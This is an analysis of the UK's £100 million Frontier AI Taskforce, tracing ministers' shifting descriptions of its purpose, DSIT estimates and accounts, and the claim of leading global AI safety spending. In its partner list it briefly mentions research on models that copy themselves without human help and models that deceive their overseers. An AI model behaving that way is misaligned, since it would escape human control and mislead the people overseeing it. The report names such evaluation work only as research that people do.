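# The £100 million for the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce: what it was for and how it was used

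## What ministers said the £100 million was for, April to November 2023

The Foundation Model Taskforce was a unit of civil servants and AI researchers inside the British government. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced an initial £100 million for it on 24 April 2023. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September and replaced it on 2 November with the AI Safety Institute, which has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. A foundation model is an AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers train on very large amounts of text, images or other data and that people can use for many different tasks.

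The Taskforce sat in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created a few months earlier from parts of the old business and culture departments. In July 2026 the government announced that it would scrap DSIT and move AI policy to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The new Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which was introduced that same month and is chaired by Lord Vallance, is a different body from the 2023 Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, 2026).

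When a minister announces a sum, the department still has to ask Parliament for the money. It does so in a Main Estimate at the start of the financial year, which runs from April to March, and a Supplementary Estimate revises the request later. The department's accounts, published after the year ends, show what it actually spent, known as the outturn. These figures can differ from one another and from the announcement, which may cover several years or leave the period open. For example, the March 2023 Budget contained about £900 million for supercomputers, but a week later the science minister, in a written answer to Parliament titled *ICT* (Freeman, 2023), still described that investment as "subject to business case approval".

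### The April announcement

The UK government first promised the Taskforce in March 2023, in a review of security and foreign policy called the Integrated Review Refresh. The Taskforce was to advance "UK sovereign capability in foundation models". Sovereign capability means a country's ability to build, run or control a technology without depending on foreign suppliers. The UK government's *Spring Budget 2023* (2023) repeated the promise two days after the review, but neither document said how much money the Taskforce would get.

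The UK government announced the £100 million on 24 April 2023 in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. It said the Taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" to create opportunities for British innovation. Ministers did not define infrastructure, but procurement is easier to interpret. It means public bodies buying AI products, with the state as an early customer for domestic firms. The first pilots in public services were due to start within six months, by late October 2023.

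The aims stated around that sentence were mostly economic. Ministers wanted sovereign capability and broad adoption of foundation models, and they cited research suggesting that wide use could triple national productivity growth. They also mentioned faster diagnosis and drug discovery, and less routine work for teachers.

The release mentioned safety from the headline onwards, and said the Taskforce would work on the safety and reliability of models to support trust and "drive their adoption". Donelan made the same link in a quoted statement and went further than the rest of the release, calling safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop" and saying the Taskforce would prioritise them. Nobody quoted in the release described a specific danger, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

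Ministers called the £100 million "initial start-up funding". They did not say what period it covered or how it would be divided between infrastructure, procurement and safety work. It was separate from the £900 million for computing, which was to pay for an exascale supercomputer and the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded computers for AI research. The supercomputer would be several times more powerful than the best existing British machines, according to the UK government's *Government commits up to £3.5 billion to future of tech and science*. According to the April release, ministers expected the Taskforce to help steer the computing money towards foundation models.

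Ministers modelled the taskforce's organisation on the Vaccine Taskforce of the COVID-19 pandemic. It would bring together people from government and industry under an outside chair, and report directly to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. Matt Clifford, chair of the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, would advise ministers on setting up the taskforce until they found a chair.

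Ministers' answers to Parliament in the following weeks differed only slightly from the April release. On 10 May the DSIT minister Scully (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the funding was for building foundation model capability, securing capabilities for "key use cases", and British leadership in safety and reliability. Two weeks later Scully told another questioner that the Taskforce would invest in opportunities "to support the development of models", and that its use cases would probably be in public services, including healthcare, and in national security. This was closer than anything in the April release to a statement that the money would help to build models.

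### The case for a national model

Several journalists had already taken the £100 million to be for developing the UK's own AI models, though ministers had not promised that. Engadget's headline was *The UK will spend £100 million to develop its own 'sovereign' AI*, and The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) reported that the Taskforce would develop foundation models. This was a natural reading, because people in British industry and universities had been asking for a state-backed language model, nicknamed BritGPT, for months.

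Tech Monitor collected arguments for building a British model. Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at the telecoms company BT, told a parliamentary committee in February 2023 that the UK was in an AI arms race and risked losing out to large technology companies unless it built its own model. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor and a research director at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, was more worried about public bodies having to feed sensitive British data to big technology firms' systems, which he called "utterly unacceptable". He said the largest obstacle to an alternative was a lack of computing power. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, raised the same concern about health service records.

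Sunak would not commit to building a national model. He told Tech Monitor that building foundation models was one of the things the government was looking at, along with access to talent and research, and that the Taskforce would advise on it. At the launch, a national model was therefore an open option for the £100 million.

Whether £100 million would have been enough to train a model depends on the model. An April 2023 briefing for the AI Council, the government's independent expert committee on AI, cited estimates of $5 million to $12 million for training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020 (Lawrence, Goldstaub and colleagues, 2023, *The UK foundation models opportunity*). The £100 million was then worth about $124.5 million, or roughly 10 to 25 times as much. But GPT-3 was no longer at the frontier, and the estimates left out maintenance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company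 Anthropic, advised against training models at all. In a personal essay of July 2023, *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, he argued that the Taskforce needed the skills to run and test models, and that training them was "a far more expensive proposition".

In the AI Council briefing, Lawrence and colleagues wanted national capability and warned of a technology gap that would be harder to close with every year of delay. Yet the institution they proposed was a "proving ground" that would test models from private industry. They took the idea from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, the American forerunner of NASA, whose laboratory tested aircraft that others had built. The government also quoted one of the briefing's contributors, Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, in its April press release. So people close to the policy could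 already use "capability" to mean the ability to examine models, well before ministers began to talk mainly about safety.

### From adoption to safety research

In *PM London Tech Week speech*, given on 12 June, seven weeks after the April release, Sunak (2023) presented the Taskforce's £100 million as money for AI safety research. He said that the pioneers of AI were themselves warning of extreme risks, and he set out a strategy in three strands. The £100 million belonged to the first, "cutting edge safety research here in the UK", and with it, he claimed, "we’re dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". The second strand was international cooperation, including a global summit on AI safety in Britain that autumn. The third was better public services and the benefits of AI, for which he cited separate funding of £900 million for computing and £2.5 billion for quantum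 technology. Opportunity was still a large part of the speech, but Sunak no longer described the £100 million as paying for it.

Sunak also announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give early or priority access to their models for research and safety purposes. That access suits a body that tests other people's models much better than one that buys software for hospitals. But not everyone understood the whole £100 million to be for safety. Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* that "some of the funding" for the safety research would come from the Taskforce, which leaves open where the rest would come from and what else the Taskforce would pay for.

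On 18 June the government appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on the state of AI. That spring he had called in the *Financial Times* for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like" AI. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as "a key focus" for "the coming months" before the summit. This is more cautious than Sunak's speech, because it sets a priority for a limited time and the same release also covers growth, public services and "seizing the extraordinary opportunities" of AI. Ministers also promised Hogarth "delegated authority", modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, so that he and his team could make decisions quickly. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, because of possible conflicts of interest.

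Hogarth used no such qualifications. In a call for recruits on Twitter, he wrote that "we have £100m to spend on AI safety", and in the official release he said safety had been under-resourced while AI capabilities raced ahead. Clark, writing a few weeks later, also saw the Taskforce as an evaluator. He considered it indispensable that the Taskforce be able to query the most advanced models independently. He ranked new tests for misuse and for models that pursue aims their makers did not intend second, and grants to outside researchers last. The staff he outlined adds up to between 15 and 20 people. Clark's company, Anthropic, was one of the three that had promised access, so he had an interest in the Taskforce, though he stressed that he was writing for himself. He wrote that the government had "allegedly allocated" about £100 million.

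The new name came with the first progress report, written by Hogarth. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) defined its mission as building a research team able to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI", frontier AI being the most capable systems at a given time. It now named specific dangers. Systems that write software well could make cyberattacks worse, and systems that model biology could add to biological threats. Hogarth gave these risks as the reason for the new name, and argued that a neutral body had to do the testing because otherwise the companies would be "marking their own homework". The advisory board included the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, and one family doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard, who was there to speak for the use of AI in everyday services. Her role is almost the only trace of the April programme in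 the report, which does not mention procurement, public-service pilots, sovereign capability or the £100 million.

### A new mission or a new emphasis

One reading of this sequence is that the Taskforce's mission changed while its funding stayed the same. In April the money was for infrastructure and procurement. By September the Taskforce was hiring researchers to test models for dangerous abilities, and nobody in government had announced that the first plan was over. Such a change would have been easy to make at that stage because there was probably little work to stop or redirect. Hogarth reported that when he arrived in June, DSIT employed only one researcher with experience in frontier AI.

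On the other reading, ministers only shifted the emphasis. Donelan had said in April that the Taskforce would put safety and reliability first, and the April release already contained the ambition to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". The older aims also survived the renaming. On 28 September the minister Viscount Camrose answered a question in the House of Lords about how the government was helping the Taskforce to "build" safe frontier models. Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said the Taskforce's mission was both to support the safe development and deployment of foundation models in the public and private sectors, improving British capabilities, and to evaluate the risks at the frontier. He then corrected the question's premise, saying the Taskforce was "not competing with the labs in building frontier AI models".

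The first reading better fits the stated uses of the money, while the second better fits the vocabulary. "Safety" occurs in every one of these texts, but its meaning changed along with the Taskforce's purpose. In April it meant the reliability that would persuade hospitals and firms to adopt AI, and in September it meant protection against threats to national security. Camrose's answer is the best evidence that the change was incomplete, because he still listed deployment first three weeks after the renaming. By then the newer account had begun to replace the older one even in descriptions of April. Computer Weekly reported in September that the government had created the body "to take forward cutting-edge AI safety research".

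These statements are good evidence of what ministers intended and which purpose they put first at a given date, but not of how the money was spent. From April to September nobody published a breakdown of the £100 million or tied it to a financial year. Hogarth's progress report ends with a note that the Taskforce, despite its start-up manner, was part of DSIT. Its spending was under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the department's and would appear in the department's annual report and accounts.

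## What budgets, accounts and progress reports show about the spending

Some of the Taskforce's money came from other departments' budgets. In a memorandum to Parliament on its 2024-25 Main Estimate, DSIT (2024) listed transfers from other departments "to support the Prime Minister’s announcement on 24 April 2023", but gave no amounts there. HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2023-24* (2024), the volume of Supplementary Estimates that went to the Commons on 27 February 2024, gives the amounts for the first year. Seven public bodies gave up a total of £20.25 million for the Taskforce. The Treasury still called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, although the AI Safety Institute had replaced it almost four months earlier.

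| Body giving up the money | Kind of budget | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Work and Pensions | Capital | £6 million |
| HM Revenue and Customs | Capital | £4 million |
| Security and intelligence agencies | Capital | £3.75 million |
| Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs | Capital | £2 million |
| Department for Transport | Resource | £2 million |
| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | Resource | £2 million |
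| Department for Culture, Media and Sport | Resource | £0.5 million |
| Total | | £20.25 million |

Resource budgets cover day-to-day running costs, and capital budgets cover things that last beyond the year. DSIT counts research and development as capital, so the £15.75 million of capital in the table could have paid for research or computers.

A budget transfer moves money from one department to another without increasing the government's total budget. If these transfers were part of the £100 million, as DSIT's reference to the April announcement suggests, about a fifth of the sum was money that other departments already had.

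The origin of the other four fifths is less clear. The Treasury keeps a Reserve for needs that arise during the year, and in February 2024 DSIT drew on it for items as small as £49,000 for AI training. DSIT did not name the Taskforce in any of its claims. The largest claim, £42.1 million, was for administration. DSIT later attributed £26.9 million of that to a back-office programme called Matrix and described the rest only as other administration costs, which could in principle include Taskforce staff.

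DSIT's budget may also have supplied some of the money. The Taskforce's transfers went into a budget line called "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", which also paid for cyber security and emergency alerts. DSIT moved a net £37.9 million of capital into that line from elsewhere in the department, without naming the programmes it was for. (The Treasury labelled this entry a decrease, but its totals only add up if it is an increase.) Some of the £100 million may also have been meant for later years, since ministers never said what period it covered.

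### Contributions in the second year

Other departments continued to contribute in 2024-25. DSIT reported a £6.5 million increase in "AI Safety Institute (AISI) contributions from several departments", which is the change in capital contributions between the 2023-24 Supplementary Estimate and the 2024-25 Main Estimate. If the starting point was the £15.75 million of capital in the table, capital contributions for 2024-25 came to about £22.25 million.

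On that assumption, other departments provided roughly £42.5 million over the two years, plus any resource money in the second year. DSIT published neither total, and these figures are budgets, which a department may not spend in full. Still, a substantial part of the funding seems to have depended on what other departments could be persuaded to give up.

By August 2024, DSIT's description of the purpose had hardly changed since the launch. It said the contributions supported the Prime Minister's announcement to help the country "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI", wording close to the title of the April 2023 press release. This description does not reflect the later turn to safety research.

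The UK government's *Supplementary Estimates, 2024-25* lists no further named transfers to the Institute, probably because the Main Estimate already included them. It does show that DSIT moved £23.9 million of capital from the same budget line to the intelligence agencies, explained only as "for AI". That is more than all seven bodies combined had given the Taskforce a year earlier. The money may have come from the Institute's budget or from another AI programme in the same line.

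### How much DSIT spent

The clearest sign in the Estimates of how fast the Taskforce was spending is that DSIT surrendered £10 million of Taskforce capital in February 2024 under Budget Exchange. This arrangement lets a department give up money it does not expect to need before the end of the year, and the Treasury adds it to a later year's budget. So with about a month of 2023-24 left, DSIT expected to underspend on the Taskforce by an amount equal to a tenth of the announced £100 million.

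An underspend is unsurprising in a body that only started hiring in the summer, and DSIT may not have lost the money. DSIT did not list the £10 million separately among the main changes to the budget line for 2024-25, but the £50.3 million it listed as internal movements and reallocations may include the £10 million.

The Taskforce's spending is part of DSIT's ordinary accounts, and the expenditure summary in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024) breaks down the core department's spending by budget line. The line that held the Taskforce's money had an outturn of £226.7 million, out of £13.1 billion for DSIT and its agencies. That is more than twice the £100 million and covers several unrelated programmes, so the Taskforce could have spent £10 million that year or several times as much.

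For 2024-25 the same line had a revised budget of £336.1 million, of which £199.7 million was capital. In its memorandum on that year's Supplementary Estimate, DSIT (2025) reported moving £4.9 million of the Institute's money from administration to capital to correct how it had classified the costs, which left the total unchanged.

In a second, larger adjustment, DSIT moved £16.2 million from programme budgets, which pay for specific activities, to administration. In one part of the memorandum, it attributed this to a long-running agreement covering both the National Cyber Security Programme and the Institute, but in another it mentioned only the cyber programme. It did not say how much of the £16.2 million was for the Institute, so the figure cannot be used to measure the Institute's running costs.

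The 2023-24 expenditure summary, the Estimates memoranda for 2024-25 and the Taskforce's two progress reports do not give a separate figure for what the Taskforce actually spent. Departments also publish monthly lists of larger payments, and contract notices that name suppliers. These would be better for tracing individual purchases, but their total would still leave out salaries and most payments between departments.

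### Researchers, partners and computing

The Taskforce's progress in 2023 gives some indirect evidence of how it used its money. Hogarth measured that progress by the research team's combined years of experience. By his count, the total rose from 3 in June, when the team had one researcher, to more than 50 in early September and 150 by the end of October. This measure overstates the progress of a team that hires a few senior people, and it doesn't show how much the team cost.

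Headcounts are more useful here. In a written answer republished by Parallel Parliament, a website that collects parliamentary records, DSIT said it had 14 researchers in the Taskforce and intended to hire more. The answer uses the name Frontier AI Taskforce, so it must date from after the renaming on 7 September. The team kept growing under the Institute. AISI's *Third progress report* counted 23 new researchers since October, and in May 2024 AISI (2024) said the team had more than 30 technical researchers.

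Salaries for a group this size would have used only a small part of the £100 million. At £200,000 a year each with overheads, a generous figure for the civil service, thirty researchers would cost £6 million a year, and the Taskforce had far fewer than thirty for most of 2023. Hogarth wrote that the government could not compete with AI companies on pay.

Some of the early staff also kept other jobs. Yarin Gal, the research director, remained an associate professor at Oxford, and two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on how the public can shape new technology, joined on secondment. Civil servants who were not researchers would add to the cost, including the Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office.

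The Taskforce also relied on outside organisations. In its second report, on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce named 11 partners:

- ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them
- OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for controlling access to data and models
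- the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Redwood Research and RAND
- Advai, Gryphon Scientific and the AI company Faculty

Hogarth did not publish the value of any contract with these organisations in either progress report, or say which of them the Taskforce was paying. The Taskforce used "partner" for quite different arrangements. It announced a "deep collaboration" with Trail of Bits on the cyber risks of frontier models, under a named specialist. The Center for AI Safety was to help it reach the wider scientific community before the summit. A paid contract to develop tests might cost far more than outreach of this kind, so the number of partners is a poor guide to spending.

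Computing is often the most expensive part of AI research, but much of the Frontier AI Taskforce's computing seems to have come from outside the Taskforce. In its first report, the Taskforce described working with No10 Data Science, a Downing Street team, to get its researchers the computers they needed at the start. It was counting on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for the University of Bristol with thousands of specialised chips, for larger experiments.

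Isambard-AI was the first part of the separately funded AI Research Resource. The Taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set it up. That help may have taken staff time, but Hogarth did not say that the Taskforce helped pay for the machine. DSIT later listed its support for the Bristol site among the commitments it had absorbed within existing budgets.

Access to the companies' models was another resource that does not appear as a purchase. In October Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce was still working with the companies to secure the access they had promised, and he mentioned no payment for it.

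The hiring and partnerships are good evidence that the Taskforce spent money on a research team and on work with outside specialists, but only weak evidence of how much it spent. They need not have cost close to £100 million by the end of 2023, and the £10 million surrender suggests that spending was behind budget.

### The cost of the AI Safety Summit

The government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request put the summit's cost to the department at £27.7 million in 2023-24. This was more than the seven bodies had transferred to the Taskforce that year. If DSIT had taken the money from the £100 million, the summit would have used more than a quarter of it.

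DSIT did not say in its answer which budget paid for the summit. The Treasury recorded a transfer of £562,000 from the Taskforce's budget line to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport for the "AI Summit". But that line also covered cyber security and emergency alerts, so the transfer does not show that DSIT charged the summit to the Taskforce.

The Taskforce and the summit also had separate teams, although they worked closely together. Hogarth wrote that the "Taskforce and Summit teams" had together held senior meetings with more than 30 countries before the summit. On the summit's first day, Taskforce researchers were to give ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress in AI. The Taskforce therefore spent some of its researchers' time on the summit, and perhaps some of its money on preparing the demonstrations, but neither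 is a reason to subtract the £27.7 million from the £100 million.

### What became of the April plans

The Taskforce published its second progress report six days after the six-month deadline for the first public-service pilots, and the report does not mention a pilot. Hogarth compared these reports to a start-up's updates to its investors, so he had good reason to include any pilot that had begun. The Taskforce had therefore probably not launched a sizeable pilot by then, though the report might have left out a small trial inside another department.

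Half of the £20.25 million in contributions came from the Department for Work and Pensions and HM Revenue and Customs, which run the benefits and tax systems. These are obvious places to pilot AI in public services, and the two departments may have expected some practical help in return. This is a guess, because the Treasury recorded no conditions or reasons for the transfers.

Other teams ran the large trials of AI in government that DSIT reported. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025) describes a pilot of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that answers questions from official guidance. More than 10,000 business users asked it almost 24,000 questions in November 2024, a year after the Taskforce's deadline. The Government Digital Service developed the chatbot and was also working with HM Revenue and Customs and the Department for Work and Pensions. The Incubator for AI, which was part of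 the Cabinet Office until July 2024, developed Redbox and Minute, two other tools on trial in DSIT.

The rules for DSIT's budget changed when these teams arrived. Each Estimate contains an "ambit", the formal description of what a department may spend money on. In the 2024-25 Supplementary Estimate, the government added the "implementation of AI solutions across government" to DSIT's ambit, which already covered "research and testing into AI". The change is consistent with a division of labour in which the Institute tested models and the digital teams put AI into public services. It does not prove that the Taskforce had lacked the authority to run pilots in 2023, because other parts of the ambit were broad.

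The idea of a national language model seems to have faded at about the same time as the pilots. Camrose's statement to the Lords in September 2023 ruled out only competing to build frontier models, which left room for a smaller British model for public bodies. But the Taskforce's plans for computing mentioned fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model), and researchers can do both with models built by others. By the time of its third progress report, the Institute had begun to work as an evaluator, testing advanced systems before their release.

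The £100 million for the Taskforce is easy to confuse with a separate £100 million for AI in healthcare, because the sums are the same size and the April plans had included medical uses. In its 2023–24 annual report, DSIT counted the healthcare fund as part of more than £1 billion for the life sciences and listed the AI Safety Institute as a separate achievement. DSIT also recorded a £6.4 million contribution to AI for healthcare in 2024–25, which came from the Office for Life Sciences under a different budget line from the Institute's. Nothing in these records links the healthcare fund to the Taskforce's £100 million.

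## The claim that no other country spent more on AI safety

The claim goes back to the London Tech Week speech of June 2023, in which Sunak said the government was dedicating more funding to AI safety than "any other government". In a tweet the same day, which ForkLog (2023) reproduced, he wrote "any other country in the world" instead. That version is harder to defend because a country's spending includes what its companies, universities and charities spend, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

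By 26 October, Sunak was saying "We've already invested £100m in a new taskforce" (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), and he again said this was more than any other country had invested. If "invested" means spent, he was almost certainly wrong, because four months later DSIT was still giving back Taskforce money it did not expect to need that year. A week after the speech, the government returned to the present tense. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (DSIT, 2023), the policy paper that launched the Institute, says the UK "is providing" more funding for AI safety than any other country, thanks to an "initial £100 million investment".

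Donelan repeated the claim at least three times on 13 December, according to the transcript of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The government repeated it in early 2024 when it responded to its consultation on AI regulation. CoinGeek's *UK pledges $126M for AI research and training* quotes the sentence, which came immediately before an announcement of more than £100 million in further AI funding for research centres, research projects and training for regulators.

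Ministers did not give a figure for another country in any of these statements, and the government does not seem to have published a comparison elsewhere. When Donelan compared Britain with the EU in December, she talked about speed, saying that Brussels officials had told her their AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years, while Britain could test models now. Sunak was more careful at the end of the Bletchley summit. BNN Bloomberg (2023) quoted him as saying that Britain was ahead of "I think any other country" in developing the tools to keep people safe, and he cited the funding as evidence.

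### How much of the £100 million was for safety

Ministers counted the whole £100 million as safety funding, but some of it may have been meant for other work. DSIT wrote in its policy paper that the Institute would continue the Taskforce's safety research and evaluations, while the "other core parts" of the Taskforce's mission, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities, would stay in the department. DSIT did not say whether any of the £100 million would stay there too.

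Outsiders had wondered from the start whether the money would go to safety. *The UK government has recently made some big investments in AI*, an online post from April 2023, said it was not yet clear what the government meant by "safety" and suggested that the money was more likely to advance AI capabilities. Later that year the chair of a Lords committee raised the shift towards safety with Camrose at a UK Parliament hearing. Donelan rejected a similar suggestion at another parliamentary hearing. "I do not see it that way", she said, because the point of dealing with the risks was to be able to seize the opportunities. She was defending AI policy in general, but her answer makes it harder to count all of the Taskforce's money as safety spending.

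If DSIT had divided the money equally between the three parts of the mission, about £33 million would have gone to safety. The real share was probably higher, since research and testing cost more than policy work, which is mostly civil servants' salaries. The comparisons that follow therefore use a third as a low estimate.

### Government bodies that test advanced models

The fairest comparison is with bodies that do the same work as the Institute, and there were hardly any in June 2023. The US government announced its own AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Congress allowed it "up to $10 million" in its first year. Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* called this a down payment. NIST was to take the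 money from its existing research budget, which Congress had just cut from $890 million to $857 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024). So the American institute, like the British Taskforce, got at least some of its money at the expense of other public work.

Canada followed in November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) gives an initial budget of C$50 million over five years for projects run by the National Research Council and grants to outside researchers.

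In its policy paper, DSIT referred to the Taskforce's funding for 2024–25, so the £100 million probably covered at least two financial years. The table below assumes two years and converts each pound to $1.245, the April 2023 rate, or to about C$1.8.

| Body | Announced sum | Period | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Taskforce, whole sum | £100 million | Two years (assumed) | £50 million |
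| UK Taskforce, if a third was for safety | £33 million | Two years (assumed) | £17 million |
| US AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | £8 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years | £6 million |

Britain comes first even on the low estimate, with about twice the American figure. The two would be level only if just a third of the £100 million was for safety and DSIT spread it over four years. These figures are all budgets, and Britain's actual spending in the first year may have been much lower.

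The period each budget covers matters more for the lower-ranked countries. In September 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* ranked the American institute last among those with announced budgets, behind the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore. That ranking is correct for total budgets. But Canada's C$50 million over five years is only about US$7 million a year, which is less than the American $10 million if that was for a single year. The Center, which was campaigning for more American funding, acknowledged the problem and called the US "middling at best" on an annual basis.

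The EU's AI Office is difficult to place in this comparison. Kroet (2024) wrote in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* that the European Commission planned to hire about 80 people for the Office and transfer another 20. It would pay for them by moving money within the Digital Europe Programme, which funds areas such as cybersecurity and supercomputing. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked what would lose funding. The Council of the European Union dealt with the Office in its 2024 budget by adjusting the remarks on the programme's budget line for support costs. The Center for AI Policy had a figure for the Office's "initial budget" but not the period it covered, so it assumed five years.

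If 100 people at the EU's AI Office each cost €150,000 a year, which is a guess, the total would be €15 million, or about £13 million. Most of that would not be for testing models, because the Office also enforces the EU's AI Act and, as the European Commission describes it, promotes "an innovative ecosystem of trustworthy AI". DSIT's top civil servant, Sarah Munby, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that in December 2023 the department had around 120 people in dedicated AI teams. The two administrations therefore had similar numbers of AI staff overall, and the difference was Britain's £100 million.

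### Research on trustworthy AI

The claim is much weaker if AI safety includes research on making all kinds of AI reliable. DSIT used a definition at least that broad in the paper where it made the claim. It defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. A project to stop a self-driving car from hitting a pedestrian would fit this definition.

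The United States funds a lot of research of this kind. Its federal agencies spent about $3.1 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2023 and had about $3.0 billion for 2024, according to NITRD, the programme through which they coordinate computing research. NITRD has no separate category for safety. The £100 million was equal to 4% of the 2023 total, so if more than that share went to safety research in DSIT's sense, the United States spent more on it in that one year than Britain had promised for the Taskforce altogether.

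That seems likely. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic research outside medicine, spent over $800 million on AI in 2023, and GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* lists trustworthy AI as one of the four areas the NSF supports. About a sixth of that spending would have matched the Taskforce's £100 million.

Some of this research is very different from the Taskforce's. The NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, and several are about robots, vehicles or power grids. One team is building a monitor that can step in when a home robot or self-driving car is about to do something unsafe, and another is testing driving software with rare scenarios. Only a Harvard project on systems like ChatGPT and one on AI-generated sequences are obviously close to the Taskforce's subject.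 Some of the money was also private. Open Philanthropy, a private grant-maker, recommended $5 million for the programme. The NSF had advertised the programme at $20 million in total, according to HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023).

The largest American figure is also the least reliable. In March 2024 the White House's *President Biden's 2025 Budget Invests in Science and Technology* (2024) requested $310 million for AI Forward, an initiative of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to develop "trustworthy technology". This is about two and a half times the £100 million, for one year. But it was a request, for a year that began in October 2024, and "trustworthy" is a broad label. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* puts all of DARPA's core AI research for that year at $314 million, so the label seems to describe nearly everything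 the agency does in AI. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* gives the aim of AI Forward as "trustworthy systems for national security missions", which includes systems that simply work well.

A smaller DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, is a better example of safety research. It developed defences against tricks such as a sticker that makes an image-recognition system mistake a tank for a school bus. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme's final year, 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Congress gave the whole AI Safety Institute the same amount.

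The broad definition would also add to Britain's total. Two days after Sunak's June speech, the public research funder UKRI announced £50 million for "safe and trustworthy" AI, Verdict reported. Of this, £31 million was for Responsible AI, a group led from the University of Southampton, though some of the rest was for using AI to reach net zero. Including all £50 million raises the American share needed to match Britain from 4% to 6%, but this still compares several years of British funding with one year of American funding.

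Sunak's claim holds if AI safety means a government's own work on testing the most advanced models. It is probably false under DSIT's published definition. The government could reply that everyone understood the claim to be about frontier AI, and much of Sunak's October speech was about extreme risks. But he also said the Institute would examine "social harms like bias and misinformation", which many other publicly funded researchers were already studying.

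### Britain's position in 2025 and 2026

Britain's lead in testing could have shrunk quickly. For fiscal year 2025, NIST requested an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, including its AI Safety Institute, according to Szakal. If Congress had approved the request and all of the money had gone to the institute, on top of its first $10 million, the American budget would have been about £46 million a year, close to the British average in the table. Federal Budget IQ expected civilian agencies to get less than they requested.

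The EU's AI Office has grown steadily. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that it had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The safety unit was somewhat larger than the British Institute's technical team in May 2024.

Britain has probably kept its lead in public money for testing frontier models, though the evidence for 2025 and 2026 is too patchy to rank countries properly. One sign is the Alignment Project, a consortium that the Institute launched to fund research on making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. The project is worth up to £15 million, according to the government's written answer *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*. This one grant programme is larger than the first-year budgets of the American and Canadian institutes combined, although some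 of the money may come from the Institute's partners.

### The AI companies

Compared with what AI companies spend, £100 million went from large to small within about a year. It would have paid for training GPT-3 many times over. A witness with 12 years' experience of investing in technology told the UK Parliament that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished in the summer of 2022, was rumoured to have cost about $60 million to train. The Taskforce's £100 million was roughly twice that. The witness expected the models of 2024 to need 10 to 100 times as much investment as GPT-4, or $600 million to $6 billion. At those prices, £100 million would have covered between a fifth and a fiftieth of the cost of one model.

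These are costs of building a product. A like-for-like comparison would use what the companies spend on safety, but they do not usually report that separately. It is also hard to define, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Comparing the British government's spending with these product costs therefore cannot show whether it spent more or less on safety than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind did.

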